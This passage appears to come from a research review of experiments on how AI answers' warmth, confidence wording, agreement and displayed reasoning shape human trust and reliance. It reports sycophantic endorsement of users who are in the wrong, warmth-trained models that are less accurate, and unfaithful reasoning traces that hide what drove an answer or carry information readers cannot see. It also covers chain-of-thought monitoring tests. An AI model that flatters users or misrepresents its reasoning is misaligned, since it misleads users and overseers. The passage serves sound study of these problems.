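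The researchers then used SFT to train five assistants on these replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They tested each against its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The originals were wrong 4–35% of the time, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase on the medical questions (8.6 points) and the smallest on general knowledge (4.9).

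The gap depended on what else the user wrote. In some versions of the test, the researchers added a sentence expressing the user's feelings or a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| Added to the question | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
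| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap. The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points. The averages in the table are near the bottom of that range or below it, so readers who know only the range may overestimate the typical effect.

Several checks support warmth as the cause:

- General ability mostly survived. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
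- Length explains little. The warm answers averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often. Adjusting for this reduces the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- Retraining alone doesn't cause the errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style, direct and neutral. Depending on the model and the test condition, errors changed by anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13.

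The cold replies were also more concise and direct, so emotional tone alone may not explain the difference. Instructing three of the models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects, so a quirk of the training data is less likely to explain the whole result.

One weakness is that the researchers compared only 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the full set could have changed in content. If GPT-4o softened some corrections when it made the replies friendlier, the models would have learned to soften corrections directly from the examples. GPT-4o also graded most of the answers, although the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgements.

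Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation tend to occur together in human writing, where people soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so training a model on one would bring out the other. If so, a model could learn to give wrong answers along with a pleasant style just by imitating people, even without being rewarded for their approval. Developers who adjust tone after testing accuracy may need to repeat the tests and include messages from users who are sad or mistaken. Testing with MMLU alone would have missed the damage in four of the five models.

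The study did not use RLHF or test users. It shows that warm models were wrong more often, but it did not test whether people believed the wrong answers, which depends on how readers respond to warmth. It also does not show that warmth must reduce accuracy. The study suggests training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, or rewarding both qualities together.

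### Rewarding an honest statement of doubt

Training can also reward a model for saying how sure it is. The abstention rewards described earlier give it only two options, to answer or to decline. A finer method asks for a probability q with each answer and subtracts a penalty when q turns out to be wrong:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. The table shows the average reward for two answers at different levels of stated confidence.

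| Chance of being right | States 100% | States 90% | States 70% | States 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The pay scheme for the code evaluators rewarded claims of certainty even from people who were guessing. Under this rule, by contrast, a model gets the highest average reward by stating its true confidence. That reward also rises with accuracy, since an honest model averages p², where p is its chance of being right. The rule also favours models that can tell their good answers from their bad ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has an average penalty of 0.21. If it can instead correctly state 90% for half its answers and 50% for the other half, the penalty falls to 0.17.

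A signal like this might have helped the evaluators in the reading experiment's control run, who had a more accurate model but couldn't tell from its arguments when to trust it.

The method needs an answer key, so it is easiest to apply where developers already have automatic checks. It also penalises mild overconfidence only slightly. In the second row of the table, claiming 100% instead of an honest 90% lowers the reward by just 0.01 points. If the developer adds a learned reward model that favours certainty by even 0.02 points, overstating confidence again earns the higher reward. The earlier audits found that many reward models score hedged answers lower, so the two rewards would conflict.

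## Experiments on wording: confidence, length, warmth and agreement

An honest statement of doubt can help readers, and a warm tone can mislead them, only if the wording changes what they believe or do. Researchers can test this without training a model. They take answers from a finished model, vary the wording, show people the different versions, and record what those people believe or do.

### What models know and what readers think they know

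Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. For the trivia, the researchers measured internal confidence by asking the model whether its own answer was true and recording the probability it assigned to "true".

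In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's ordinary explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the internal confidence. The researchers then scored people and models on calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) and on discrimination. For discrimination, they compared every right answer with every wrong one:

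discrimination = (pairs in which the right answer got more confidence) / (all pairs)

Suppose a reader is 90% and 60% confident in two right answers, and 80% and 50% confident in two wrong ones. Matching each right answer with each wrong one makes four pairs. The reader is more confident in the right answer in three of them, so the score is 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, readers |
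|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the two error columns, and the discrimination gap is the difference between the last two columns. The discrimination gap was similar for all three models, at 0.14 to 0.19. The calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers overestimated these models. It was only 2 points for GPT-4o mini.

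The amount of overestimation depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who knew its normal record would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who thought they knew a topic well were not detectably better at this (0.60 against 0.58 for GPT-3.5).

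Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model with useful internal confidence would write explanations that hide it. RLHF may have taught models to write the detailed, convincing explanations that raters like, and a model that has already given an answer may tend to produce text that supports it. The experiment can't separate these causes because it included no base models. The prompt may also have contributed, since it gave the model its own answer and called for an explanation but not for any doubts.

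### Length and belief

In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that varied in stated confidence and length. Each explanation opened with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The shortest gave only that phrase and the answer, in about nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115.

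For all three models, readers trusted answers more when the phrases expressed more confidence. They also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer. The evidence for this was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against the bare phrase. A Bayes factor of 25 means that the data are 25 times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none. It measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. But the extra text didn't help readers find errors. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase, and the Bayes factor moderately favoured no difference.

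This seems to conflict with the earlier audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people chose padded answers only about a third of the time. People in the audit compared two versions of an answer side by side, so they could see that one wasted words. Readers in this experiment saw one version, as chat users normally do. The longer explanations also added reasons, which can make an answer more believable whether or not it is right, so the result doesn't show that word count alone impresses readers.

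### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then used the same ratings to simulate a model whose wording reflected its internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, the rule was to say "I am not sure" when confidence was 65% or lower, "I am somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "I am sure" above that. They kept only the ratings where the phrase the reader had seen happened to follow the rule.

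| Model | Readers' calibration error, default → matched | Readers' discrimination, default → matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 → 15.0 points | 0.59 → 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 29.1 → 22.5 points | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.5 → 11.1 points | 0.59 → 0.69 |

Matching closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. For GPT-4o mini, readers even became better calibrated than the model's own probabilities.

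These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on these same ratings. Across all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an average error of 20.3 points and an average discrimination score of 0.65, which is still better than with default explanations.

The content of the explanations changed along with the confidence phrase. To produce the doubtful versions, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was not sure, so some of those versions argued against the answer. In one, on a physics question, the model wrote that it wasn't sure the answer was A and ended by stating that the correct answer was D. Another experiment, with 81 people, reduced this problem by having the models rewrite their default explanations to sound more or less sure. Discrimination again rose, to 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2, so the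 gain doesn't depend on one way of producing the wording.

Matched wording helped people see which answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also answered the questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

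### Hedging when people can check

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look for answers on the web. One group had no AI help, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant. The researchers adapted these answers from real output of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong.

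One of these groups saw answers with no added hedge. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". In the last, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like…". The answers were otherwise identical across the groups.

| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly | Confidence in its answers (1–5) | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
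|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

(The 58.4% is how often people without the assistant reached the same answer on their own.)

First-person hedges differed significantly from plain answers on all four measures, while impersonal hedges did not differ significantly on any. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

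The study by Kim and colleagues offers only thin evidence that "I'm not sure" works and "It's not clear" doesn't. When they compared the two kinds of hedge directly, the only significant difference was in willingness to use the assistant. In the impersonal group ("It's not clear"), people agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of plain ones, a significant difference. In the first-person group ("I'm not sure"), they agreed with 73.4% of hedged answers and 79.5% of plain ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

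The hedges in this experiment didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the assistant hedged both equally often. Rejecting every hedged answer without checking would have made someone right half the time on those questions, the same as accepting them all. The gain in accuracy must therefore have come from people looking things up or thinking harder. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. Yet they were almost as accurate on questions with plain answers as on those with hedged ones (73.6% and 75.7%). Seeing a few hedges may have made people more careful with all of the assistant's answers.

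That kind of general caution is useful when half of an assistant's answers are wrong. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, it would mostly slow people down and could lead them to reject good answers. In this experiment, the people without an assistant got the most questions right and took 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 for people given plain answers.

Hedging had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or human-like people found the assistant, or on how well they thought they understood when it might be wrong. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, now uses first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance. It warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

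### The same phrase from a different speaker

How much people rely on a confidence phrase can depend on the other phrases an AI agent uses. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, described earlier, people decided whether to rely on an agent after seeing only the opening words of its answer. *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, used this game again but varied the rest of the agent's behaviour. One agent mixed moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's…" with very confident ones, and another mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. The 50 participants relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time with the confident agent and 57% with the doubtful one. For "I'm pretty sure it's…", the difference was 20%.

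People seem to learn how a particular speaker uses words and adjust how they interpret that speaker. If so, a developer who matches phrases to probabilities can't rely on a survey alone for what the phrases mean, because what users take "fairly sure" to mean will shift with how often the assistant says "certain".

In another experiment, 50 new participants played with three agents that used the same mixture of phrases. Two were called Agent37821 and Gordon, and the third, Marvin, began half of its answers with "I'm happy to help!" When the agents used moderate phrases, participants relied on the answer 47% of the time with Agent37821, 49% with Gordon and 53% with Marvin. The figure was 57% for Marvin's answers that began with the greeting, so the rest must have averaged about 48%, no higher than Gordon's. The greeting seems to have made people rely more on the answers it introduced, but not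 on Marvin's other answers. Participants rated all three agents about equally competent, at 2.9 to 3.1 out of 5.

The reported significance tests for these differences are not reliable. The researchers drew 1,000 random resamples of the data for each condition and treated each one as a separate observation, which makes almost any difference look significant. An eight-point effect from a greeting is plausible, but confirming it would take a larger test.

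Larger experiments on human-like design have found modest effects on how people see a chatbot. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of a financial adviser chatbot that differed in photo, name and writing style. Human-like writing had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, but the design as a whole explained only 1.6% of the variation in people's ratings. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study of 2,400 people in several countries, a more human-like chatbot scored higher on seven of ten human qualities but did not seem more intelligent or competent.

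Companies and journalists also describe AI products in human terms, which is separate from the wording of the products' own answers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which such descriptions had no overall effect on people's judgements.

### Two tests of warmth

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested warmth in a setting close to ordinary use. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Half the answers were right. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and a friendly offer to continue at the end. Participants could question the chatbot further or look anywhere online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

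When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (95% interval about 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds, p = 0.030). Someone with average scores on the study's other measures would agree with 53% of wrong answers instead of 35%.

When the chatbot was right, the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.057), so the paper emphasises the danger when it was wrong. But the two effects were almost the same size, at 2.1 and 1.9 times the odds. The data fit a simpler account in which warmth makes people a little more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot says, which would help them when it is right and harm them when it is wrong.

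Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people chose the correct answer or whether they checked. Checking was mostly habitual, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People's trust in chatbots predicted whether they checked much better than any feature of the answer did.

Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they had decided what to trust. Four counted it against the chatbot and three in its favour. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth works subconsciously. This is possible, but participants weren't asked about tone, so others may have noticed the warmth without mentioning it. The neutral chatbot scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.7 for the warm one, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a very warm one.

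The same researchers got a different result in a second experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It gave everyone the same arguments, but its tone was either neutral or warm, and for some participants it explained the arguments using their job, studies or hobbies.

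The researchers measured persuasion by how far people's confidence in the experts fell, on a scale from 0 to 100. The neutral assistant without personalisation was the most persuasive. Adding warmth alone made the fall 7.2 points smaller (p = 0.031), and adding personalisation alone made it 7.1 points smaller (p = 0.033). Adding both made it 3.6 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.285).

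Perhaps personal references suit a friendly assistant but seem odd from a neutral one, and praise and emojis look out of place in a discussion of flood risk. The researchers offer explanations of this kind but did not test them. The effects are also uncertain, because the study was only large enough to reliably detect effects about a third bigger than these, and the separate effects of warmth and personalisation were no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for length and readability.

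People's decisions didn't differ detectably between the four versions, and neither did their trust in the assistant. Of those who had first approved the experts' budget, 54–60% rejected it after the chat, depending on the version. The scenario had no right answer, so these reversals show that the assistant influenced people, but not that they overrelied on it.

Across these experiments, a warm tone has a small effect that changes direction with the setting. But fine-tuning models to be warm also made them wrong more often, so a model trained this way could mislead more people even if they ignored its tone.

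### Agreement with a friendly or a neutral voice

A friendly assistant often also takes the user's side, so the effects of tone and agreement are easy to confuse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied the two separately in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026).

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as lying or forging a signature. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user far more often than human replies, which did so 39% of the time. The paper's headline claim that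 AI affirms users "49% more often than humans" must refer to percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effect on users. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that took one of these positions. The table shows the estimated effect of an endorsing model compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

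| Outcome | Dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Dilemma, source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
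| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

In the first experiment, half of the replies were warm and informal and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not change the effect of agreement on either. The estimate for agreement was precise to within about 0.3 points, so a half-point effect of tone would probably have shown up. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply. These people trusted the writer more, by 1.09 points for integrity, but the reply did not influence them more than it influenced the others.

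Every comparison is between an adviser who endorses and one who criticises, so some of the effect may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. No comparison includes a neutral adviser, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault, so greater certainty was not necessarily a mistake. The Reddit dilemmas give better evidence of misjudgement, because a crowd had already judged the person whose role participants played to be in the wrong.

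Users don't seem to notice that an endorsing model is biased. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a news article from the lead researchers' university, reports that participants rated the endorsing and critical models equally objective. Neither was objective, since both took a fixed side. Users who believe such a model weighed the case impartially misunderstand how it reached its answer. This mistake may matter, because agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

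### Is style to blame?

Agreement is hard to classify as presentation, because telling someone they acted reasonably makes a claim about what they did, and criticising them makes the opposite claim. When Cheng and colleagues varied agreement in their experiments, they therefore changed the content of the advice, and this had large effects. Changing only the tone had no detectable effect on people's judgements.

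Stated confidence is partly content, because "I'm not sure" is a claim about how reliable the answer is, and readers are right to use it if it is honest. Length is partly content too, since longer explanations usually contain more reasons. When researchers change something closer to pure style, such as a name, a greeting or an emoji, the effects are smaller and less consistent. This counts against the idea that a friendly style is the main thing that misleads people, at least in a single session. None of these experiments followed people who used the same warm assistant for months.

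A neutral tone can make flattery harder to recognise. The Stanford article describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to have pretended for two years, to a girlfriend, that they were unemployed. The model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It never told the user that they were right, and it used no emojis or praise. In the tone experiment, agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.57 points more in the neutral style than in the warm one. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that people may find agreement somewhat more credible when the tone is neutral.

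Developers who want to reduce sycophancy will therefore have to change what the model concludes as well as how it sounds. Wording can still help change the conclusion, because a model's next words depend on the ones it has already written. The Stanford team found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical of the user.

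## Experiments on explanations and displayed reasoning

A user who doubts an answer can look at the reasons given for it. Chat products offer three kinds of text that seem to show where an answer came from. The most familiar is an explanation within the answer, such as a few sentences on why a contract clause is invalid. The second is a reasoning trace, which comes before the answer and so can influence it. The third is a short, readable summary of the trace.

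Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the raw reasoning trace. A summary can mislead users because it may misstate the trace or because the trace itself may misstate the model's computation.

### How closely the text follows the computation

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a readable trace can fail to reflect what the model did:

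- The model settles on an answer first and then writes reasons for it.
- The model needs the extra text to work out the answer, because each token gives the network another round of calculation, but the words don't describe that calculation.
- The model carries information in its exact choice of words, which an ordinary reader can't see.

Each failure needs its own test. Researchers can detect reasons written after the fact by adding a hint to the prompt. Suppose a model answers B, but switches to C when the prompt mentions that a professor favours C. If the trace gives reasons for C without mentioning the professor, it leaves out what changed the answer. To test for the second failure, researchers alter or delete parts of the trace and check whether the answer gets worse. To test for the third, they paraphrase the trace, since a drop in accuracy would mean that the exact wording mattered.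 Davies and Bearman reviewed what the leading developers had published up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of such tests.

The published results are mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites earlier hint tests in which reasoning models often mentioned the hint in fewer than one case in five. It also cites a comparison of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted a model's score better than size did. In another experiment it cites, rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10–14 points while accuracy held steady. Newer models do not necessarily reveal more in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its trace.

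Explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models predicted other models' behaviour more accurately when given those models' explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

But an explanation can score well on the prediction test and still describe the computation wrongly, because predicting what a model will do is easier than describing how it does it. For example, the model that adds 47 and 38 with circular representations gives the explanation that it carried the one. This describes the wrong method, but readers could still use it to predict correctly that the model will also get 47 plus 39 right.

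*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. A faithfulness test that compares only one run with another may wrongly count this random variation as unfaithfulness.

### Self-reports that follow a tool's description

Models also describe their own condition, as in "I feel more confident now". *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such descriptions stay the same when only the language around a task changes. Four models (Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model had to describe its state and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

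In some runs, the models could also call a tool described as clearing internal caches and resetting the system to a neutral state, though it did neither. In the control runs, they had a plain status check instead. After a call to the "reset" tool, ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. Opus 4.5, for example, went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". The task was still impossible, and none of the 200 runs succeeded. Ratings fell less after the status check in all four models, and did not change in Opus 4.5.

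The tool's description affected ratings more than its reply did. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the reply neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. Telling the models to treat the soothing language as cosmetic did not suppress the effect in two of the four.

Ratings may have fallen partly because the description told models to use the tool when they noticed strain, so they probably used it when their ratings were high and likely to come down anyway. This can't explain the whole fall, because ratings were also lower over whole sessions with the reset tool than over sessions with the status check. Szeider leaves open whether the models misreported an internal state or whether the description changed the state itself. Either way, the reports were a poor guide to how the task was going.

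### Can people use a trace to spot errors?

Palod and colleagues tested what people do with such texts. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The researchers picked four right answers and four wrong ones for each person. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $3 for taking part, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

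Each group of 25 people saw one of five versions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o mini
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that it was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 argued both for and against it

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. When half of all answers are wrong, the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) follows from two other figures that the paper gives:

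false acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

With the trace, people accepted 76.0% of the right answers (recall), and 57.9% of the answers they accepted were right (precision). They therefore accepted about 55% of the wrong answers.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
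| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

The paper's figures for traces don't support the abstract's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about two. Even that two-point rise is doubtful, because another table in the paper lists the false acceptance rates directly, as 54.2% for the answer alone and 54.0% with the trace. False trust, as the paper measures it, was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the trace.

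People told right answers from wrong ones equally well with the trace and with the two-sided explanation, yet the abstract also describes the two-sided explanation as the only version that genuinely helped them do this. The trace made people accept more right answers, and the two-sided explanation also made them reject more wrong ones.

Whether traces or two-sided explanations are more useful depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose the same rates held for an assistant that is right 95 times in 100. People who saw traces would judge about 74 of every 100 answers correctly, and people who saw two-sided explanations about 67, because they would reject many more correct answers. They would also accept slightly fewer wrong ones, which might make two-sided explanations worthwhile in medicine but not where mistakes do little harm.

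All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so two groups would need to differ by roughly 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and by more because each person judged several answers. The two-sided explanation's advantage of six or seven points is well below that. The effect of the trace on right answers is borderline.

### The best-liked account came from another model

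Participants also said whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83.0% of the time, the two-sided one 72.4%, the summary 64.0% and the trace 56.5%. The one-sided explanations could not have been records of how the AI reached its answers, because DeepSeek V3 wrote them afterwards to defend answers that a different model had already given. Only the trace contained text that R1 had written while working towards its answer.

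Some participants may have taken the question to mean "does this help me see how one could get this answer?", and a tidy argument helps readers see that. This confusion is the relevant misreading, because a clear argument for an answer feels like an account of where the answer came from.

People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, and those who didn't accepted it 36% of the time. The second group judged more accurately (67% correct against 56%), because most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. A muddled trace may serve as a warning, but people who had already decided an answer was wrong may also have marked its trace down. If muddled traces do warn readers, a product that turns them into smooth summaries removes a useful signal. In this experiment, summaries produced fewer correct judgements than full traces, though by only four points.

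### Reasoning shown to people who know more than the AI

People solving the exam problems had little to weigh against the AI's argument. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) examined the opposite case, in which the person has important information that the AI lacks. In the experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, both the participant and the AI saw a candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined who was a good hire. The researchers told participants plainly that the AI didn't have this rating.

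In every round, people made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, and the others also saw brief or extensive reasoning adapted from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information | Agreement, person knows more | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
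| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants did use the extra rating, agreeing with the AI less often once they had it. But those who saw the AI's reasoning still agreed with it about four percentage points more often than those who didn't. The reasoning could not have taken personality fit into account, so it was no good reason for participants to discount their own information. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference.

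The smaller gains in the last column partly reflect better early decisions as well as worse later ones. People who saw the AI's reasoning made slightly more accurate decisions in the first 20 rounds, when deferring to the AI was sensible, so they had less room to improve. The difference in agreement is clearer evidence that displayed reasoning makes people more likely to follow the AI, though the effect is small and comes from an artificial task where nobody received feedback.

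### Errors and tone inside the reasoning

People might resist a bad argument if they noticed what was wrong with it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one moral situation each, presented in an image and a short text, with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

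| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice. Since 15.5% of people reported an error even in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but they have to work out that a step is missing, and some may have thought the step too obvious to state. Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning by six real models. People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23).

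The researchers also varied the tone by changing words such as "might" to "definitely". People reported errors 50.4% of the time when the reasoning sounded hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it sounded confident. Neither agreement nor trust changed detectably. The researchers interpret the drop in reported errors as evidence that a confident tone makes people scrutinize the reasoning less.

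These percentages seem to include the cases with sound reasoning, where a reported error is a false alarm. In the flawed cases alone, people reported errors about 58% of the time, well above all three figures for tone. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, although the researchers report that the effect was largest for missing steps. In the experiments on "I'm not sure", doubt about an answer could change what people accepted. Here agreement did not change, so hesitant wording inside an argument seems mainly to affect how closely people read it.

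### Sources and contradictions

Readers who can't judge an answer's reasoning may still be able to check it against other sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. The researchers then tested the effects of sources and contradictions on 308 people. Each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

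| Answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

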